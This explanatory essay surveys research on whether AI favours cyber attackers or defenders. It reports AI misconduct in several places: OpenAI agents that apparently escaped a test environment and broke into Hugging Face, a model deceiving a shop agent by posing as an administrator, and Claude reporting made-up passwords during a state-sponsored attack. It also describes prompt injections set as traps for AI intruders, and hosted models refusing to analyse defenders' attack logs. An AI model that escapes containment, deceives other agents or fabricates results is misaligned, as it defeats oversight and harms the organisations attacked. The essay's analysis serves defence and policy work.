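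Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, makes the same general point about the number of attacks. He also notes that people measure the balance by cost, damage, political influence or even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. He doubts that a single measure would be useful.

### Nine arguments for each side

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments for each side from earlier research and asked how AI would affect them. Arguments in the same row of the table do not correspond to each other.

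| In favour of defenders | In favour of attackers |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers have to get through | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can limit the damage in advance, for example with backups | Attackers choose their targets |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose the time |
| Defenders can install powerful computers on site | Attackers choose the goal |
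| Attackers have to get past every layer of defence | Targets are usually easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Defenders have to keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders need more approvals before they can act |
| Attackers risk retaliation or arrest | Many programs repeat the same mistakes |
| Most attacks are illegitimate | One weak component can expose many organisations |

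Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so he gives no overall verdict. According to CSET's summary, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does their work reliably and they keep up with new discoveries, but this is "far from guaranteed".

### An attacker needs only one opening

Defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to succeed only once, according to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). AI worsens this imbalance by making each attempt cheaper.

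But one opening is rarely enough to complete an attack. Someone who breaks into an employee's laptop at the phishing company still has to find the email archive, get permission to read it and copy it out. A defender who notices any of these steps can stop the attack. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming that an attack takes ten steps and that detection at any step ends it.

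| Chance of detection at each step | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% | 62% |
| 70% | Less than 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Better detection at each step has a large effect because the improvements multiply. The calculation assumes that steps and attempts are independent. In practice, a defender can learn from a failed attempt and block the next one. But some attacks need far fewer than ten steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private information directly from many web servers. If an attack needs only two steps and the defender has a 50% chance of detecting each one, a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time.

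Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He argues that AI is much better at detection, which defenders depend on, than at deception, which attackers depend on. In one of his cases, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude do 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets in 2025, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords it had made up. In another, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but had to write more than 1,000 prompts. Human hackers had stolen over 15 times as much data a month earlier.

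These cases involve older models. Maschmeyer's essay came out the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In August he returned to the argument in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which says that Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents "almost instantly" because they were noisy. But nobody acted on the alert in time, so the noise did little to stop them.

Evidence on whether AI is getting better at deception is mixed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection. But OpenAI's GPT-Red deceived a shop agent by pretending to be a trusted administrator. According to Lohn, detection has mathematical limits, so a sufficiently quiet intruder can escape even a very capable AI. An intruder that quiet usually has to work slowly, which gives up much of the advantage of using AI.

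### Attackers get clearer feedback

An exploit either works or fails, so an AI attacker that tries 10,000 exploits gets 10,000 clear results to learn from. A defender who sees no alerts for a month does not know whether the defences worked, nobody attacked, or an intruder went unnoticed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that these clear results make attack well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a measurable result to reward.

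The National Academies also argue that AI can readily speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people, but that it is harder to speed up defensive work, such as checking alerts and coordinating a response across several teams.

Defenders can use the same feedback to test a fix, because an exploit that worked before the fix should fail afterwards. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* (2026) describes how the company's agents do this for its own systems. They set up a copy of a service on a disposable machine, reproduce a flaw, write a fix and test the result. OpenAI started with a campaign involving more than 250 people. Agents identified 37% of the reported flaws as duplicates and could reproduce 19.5% of the findings on a running system. After this test, the false positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes.

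The other fixes may still have left some routes to the flaw open despite the last figure, because a team normally undoes a fix when it causes trouble. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had accepted were not yet running on all its machines. If an exploit fails against the repaired code, that is therefore weak evidence of early repair until someone repeats the test on the machines in use.

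Defenders can test their detection by attacking their own network and measuring how long it takes someone to notice. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to train attacking agents for this purpose inside audited cyber ranges, keep them there, and use their discoveries to write fixes and train defence-only agents. Developers would release the defensive agents but decide who can use each attacking model based on its measured capabilities.

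This plan depends on keeping the attacking agents inside the range. Five months after Zhuo and colleagues published it, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Practice also transfers less well to real defence than to real attacks. An exploit that works on an exact copy of a program will usually work on the original, but a defender's false alarms depend on what real staff do. The agents that Nyberg and colleagues trained in a simulator prevented most of the attacker's damage but shut down too many healthy machines.

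### Software has a limited number of flaws

If a program has a limited number of flaws, every repair leaves fewer for attackers. Defenders can search their code before they release it, and they can often use stronger models than attackers have. OpenAI describes access to the code and earlier access to models as defenders' two structural advantages. Lohn thinks it is possible that AI defenders will fix most flaws and leave even superhuman attackers with nothing to exploit.

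He also describes how a much better defender could still lose. Suppose the defender finds and fixes a million flaws or methods of attack, and a weaker attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if the defender missed even one of that thousand. If the defender has found 99.9% of everything there is to find, and the attacker's thousand are a random selection, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one that the defender missed. At 99.99%, the chance is about 10%.

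The outcome changes if the defender finds everything that a weaker attacker can find. Different language models tend to find the same easy flaws, so it helps the defender to search before the attacker does, using a similar or better model.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 20 a month to a program, and defenders remove 10% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws then settles at 200, where defenders remove 20 a month, as many as programmers add. If AI helps defenders remove 20% a month, the number falls to 100. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code, and that code is just as faulty, the number goes back to 200. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new flaws in over 10% of cases. In *The Defender's Window* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Brockman says the company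 has begun training its models to write much more secure code, which would reduce the number of flaws added to new programs if it works.

Old equipment and slow updates can let attackers keep exploiting flaws after they are discovered. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, where affected hardware can stay in use for decades. Companies also have good reasons to test updates before installing them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights.

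Adkins, Evron and Schneier imagine companies using their own AI to find and repair flaws in the software they use, without waiting for slow updates from its maker (*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security, 2025). They call this speculation and question whether the repairs would be correct and who would be liable for them. The tests of AI-written fixes suggest that correctness would be a serious problem.

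The finite-flaws argument is strongest for one well-maintained program whose users update quickly, and much weaker for a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update.

### Both sides can use the same models

Knowing how to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares this to medicine, where doctors cannot learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work. If each improvement in AI helped both sides equally, neither would gain an advantage.

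However, developers give their strongest security models to selected defenders first, so these defenders get the improvements before attackers do. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers. OpenAI's April action plan describes the goal as equipping trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt.

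Sources disagree about how long this head start lasts. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones. Brockman wrote in August that some were only a few months behind in security work. Schneier overstated their progress in July when he wrote that smaller open-source models, especially in groups, were already as good as the leading ones. In ExploitGym's May results, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 was far behind Mythos Preview, though by October its successor GLM 5.3 could turn fixes for Firefox into exploits. Schneier's broader point that restrictions gain only limited time fits this record, and the National Academies also expect limits on access not to last.

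Restrictions can also hurt defenders, as when hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs. Defenders without approved access may have to use the same open-weight models as criminals.

Defenders have more control over computing power inside their own networks than intruders do. They can connect a large model directly to their logs, while an intruder has to run a small model on a compromised machine or send data out and risk detection. Lohn notes that this advantage does not apply outside the defender's network. An attacker can search open-source code for flaws on a private machine without the defender seeing it.

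Attackers can usually adopt new AI models faster than defenders. A criminal group can start using a model on the day it comes out, while a company may need a purchasing decision, a legal review and permission to connect the model to its systems. Lohn points out that faster AI helps attackers more when these approvals hold up the defence. The company can approve some tools and emergency actions in advance, but doing so increases the risk of mistakes.

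### A skilled attacker can invent something new

A security-specialised AI learns from past attacks, so it may fail against a human-level attacker who invents a new one. Sommer and Paxson made this argument about intrusion detectors, and it is still an open question whether it also holds for general language models.

Some defences work without recognising the attack. For example, if the phishing agent cannot open other mailboxes, even a new kind of prompt injection cannot make it do so. Lohn adds that defenders can build in delays, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or by holding a large file transfer until a person approves it. The phishing company could hold every export of more than 1,000 emails for an hour. This would slow a thief using an unknown method, but it would also slow a lawyer who needs the emails for a court case.

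Mathematical proof goes further. Suppose engineers want to be certain that the attachment program never writes a file name outside the space set aside for it. They state this as a precise rule, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code follows it for every possible file, including files used in attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This has been too difficult for people to do for most software, but Brockman expects AI to make it practical because OpenAI's models are so good at mathematical proofs. Lohn thinks that if more software were proved this way, even superhuman attackers would have fewer ways in.

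A formal proof of a program's security covers only the rule that the engineers wrote down. It would not stop a thief who logs in with a real password, and nobody can write a precise rule that separates every phishing email from every genuine one. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, which was not true of processors with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws.

Organisations can also limit how much damage any attack could do. Lohn's examples include secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots. AI could weaken this protection if organisations remove manual controls or staff forget how to use them. A self-driving car without a steering wheel, for example, would be hard to control after an attack on its software.

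The Irregular Warfare Initiative essay recommends a defence aimed specifically at AI attackers. A company can fill its network with false information, tasks that waste an agent's computing budget, and prompt injections meant for intruders. Unlike a proof or an access limit, this defence depends on predicting which tricks will work on the attacker's model. Newer models resist prompt injection better, so the company would have to keep testing its traps and make sure that they do not catch its own agents.

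### Predictions for the next few years and the long run

| Source | Next few years | Long run | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Probably favours attackers | May favour defenders | Investment and better coordination |
| Maschmeyer | Gives attackers an opening against slow adopters | Favours defenders, especially large ones | Faster patching, wide use of AI, and no new kind of AI that deceives better |
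| CSIS | Severe vulnerability until new defences are in place | AI can transform defence | Fast, deliberate deployment |
| OpenAI | Gives defenders a temporary head start | May favour defenders | Defenders act before open-weight models catch up |
| Adkins, Evron and Schneier | May tip the balance further towards attackers | Uncertain | AI makes finding and repairing flaws routine |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Favours attackers | Depends on what defenders do now | Defenders learn to use attacking AI safely |
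| Lohn | No single answer | No single answer | Depends on the task, the attacker and the defender |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, says that defenders are in a brief "window" in which AI can give them an advantage. The National Academies expect the same period to favour attackers. The two seem to contradict each other largely because OpenAI looks at who has the strongest models, while the National Academies look at how quickly each side can put AI to use. A software company with early access to models and fast updates could be ahead of attackers while most of its customers are behind. OpenAI also sells security models, so it benefits if companies believe they have to act quickly.

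Maschmeyer's long-run prediction is mainly about conflict between states. He expects large organisations to become harder to attack but ordinary crime to get a major boost, because small organisations cannot afford the same defences. Defence could therefore win in the long run for a bank but not for a small clinic.

### Why hospitals and small firms are more exposed

The high cost of skilled hackers used to give small organisations some protection. Suppose a successful attack on a small clinic brings in $10,000. If each attempt takes a hacker 20 hours, valued at $60 an hour, it costs $1,200, so the attacks are profitable only if more than 12% succeed. If an AI attempt costs $50, the success rate only has to exceed 0.5%. The attacker can then make money from an unreliable AI by trying thousands of clinics, as Zhuo and colleagues warn.

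They also consider the objection that criminals will avoid AI because it is unreliable. They reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, but criminals used them because they were profitable. This reply is convincing for criminals who do not care which clinic pays, but weaker for a spy who needs one particular document and might permanently lose access after one mistake that gets noticed.

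Ee and Kraprayoon argue that early access to a model is not enough for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often have old systems and few security staff. In the table's imaginary example, selected defenders get a model eight months before attackers get a similar open-weight one.

| | Large software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for access | None | 4 months |
| Setting up tools and training staff | 1 month | 3 months |
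| Finding and fixing the worst weaknesses | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 4 months | 13 months |
| Position when attackers catch up | Finished 4 months earlier | Needs another 5 months |

Even with immediate access, this hospital would need nine months and finish a month too late. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital systems. CSIS wants Congress to fund similar work for small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities.

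AI companies have also promised help. In an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI tools and practical support. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access to its security products, training, technical support and partnerships. If OpenAI spread this over 100,000 organisations, each would get $10,000, enough to pay a specialist at $60 an hour for about four weeks. The specialist could fix the worst mistakes at a small clinic in that time, but there would be no money left to pay anyone to watch the clinic's network afterwards.

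Lohn raises the possibility that if expert-level AI becomes cheap and can work without supervision, a small organisation could be harder to attack than a large one, because it has fewer machines and accounts to protect. Brockman gives a small example from his personal website, where GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Many of these weaknesses were probably not exploitable on their own, and a simple website is much easier to repair than a hospital's systems, where a bad change could interrupt treatment.

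A small organisation, such as a hospital, can also pay a security provider to defend it instead of hiring its own experts. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving such providers early access to strong models, because one provider can protect many customers. But an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to reach all its customers, so the provider's own systems need stronger protection than any one customer's.
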